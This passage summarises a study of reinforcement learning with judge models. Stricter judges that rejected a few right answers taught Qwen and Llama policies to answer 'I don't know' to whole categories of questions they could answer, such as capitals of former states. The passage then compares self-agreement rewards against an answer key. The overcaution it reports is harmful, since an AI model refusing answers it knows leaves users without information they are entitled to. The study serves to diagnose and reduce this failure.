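A judge can also do harm by rejecting right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept.

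At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, so that in some runs they accepted only about 35% of the original policy's answers. With a stricter Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that it had known before training, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known.

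None of these test questions appeared in training. Of the 750 training questions, Llama had correctly answered only 12 about capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could have such a large effect, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of the questions about unseen capitals when they accepted all 12, 85% when they rejected four and 97% when they rejected all 12.

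The policy could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. Overall accuracy and the number of refusals would not have revealed the problem, because the policy refused about as many questions it could answer as one trained with equally frequent random rejections, and differed only in the kind of question it refused.

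A panel of five judges was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it had the same blind spot because its members tended to reject the same right answers. At the same strictness, training with its majority vote made Llama refuse to answer on 95% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen on 85%. A less strict panel might have done less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train with one.

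Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. Policies often memorised a wrong answer that the judge had rewarded, but only for that question. Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly. Training with an answer key or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training without outside knowledge.

This raises the question of whether the policy needs an outside judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned it. They scored the results on a scale where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" counts as 50.

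| Reward | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, NQ-Open | Llama, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 63.3 | 50.7 | 80.7 | 78.8 | 61.1 |
| Strict Qwen3.5-9B judge | 66.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Self-agreement | 71.2 | 65.9 | 57.7 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 60.9 |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 69.3 | 55.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 65.2 |

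On average, self-agreement came within 0.2 points of the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). It also largely avoided the blind spot. Llama refused 11% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 9%.

The answer key for NQ-Open rejected more than a third of right answers, which makes self-agreement look better in the comparison than it should. On the other two question sets, self-agreement scored an average of 1.2 points below the key. It did worst with Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident and 20 matching answers out of 32 were too weak a sign that an answer was correct. Requiring 27 matches brought it level with the answer key, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions.

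These runs also lasted only 120 steps, and the votes were collected before training began, so the policy could not influence the votes. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study of longer training on large datasets, every reward of this kind caused collapse by about 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings.
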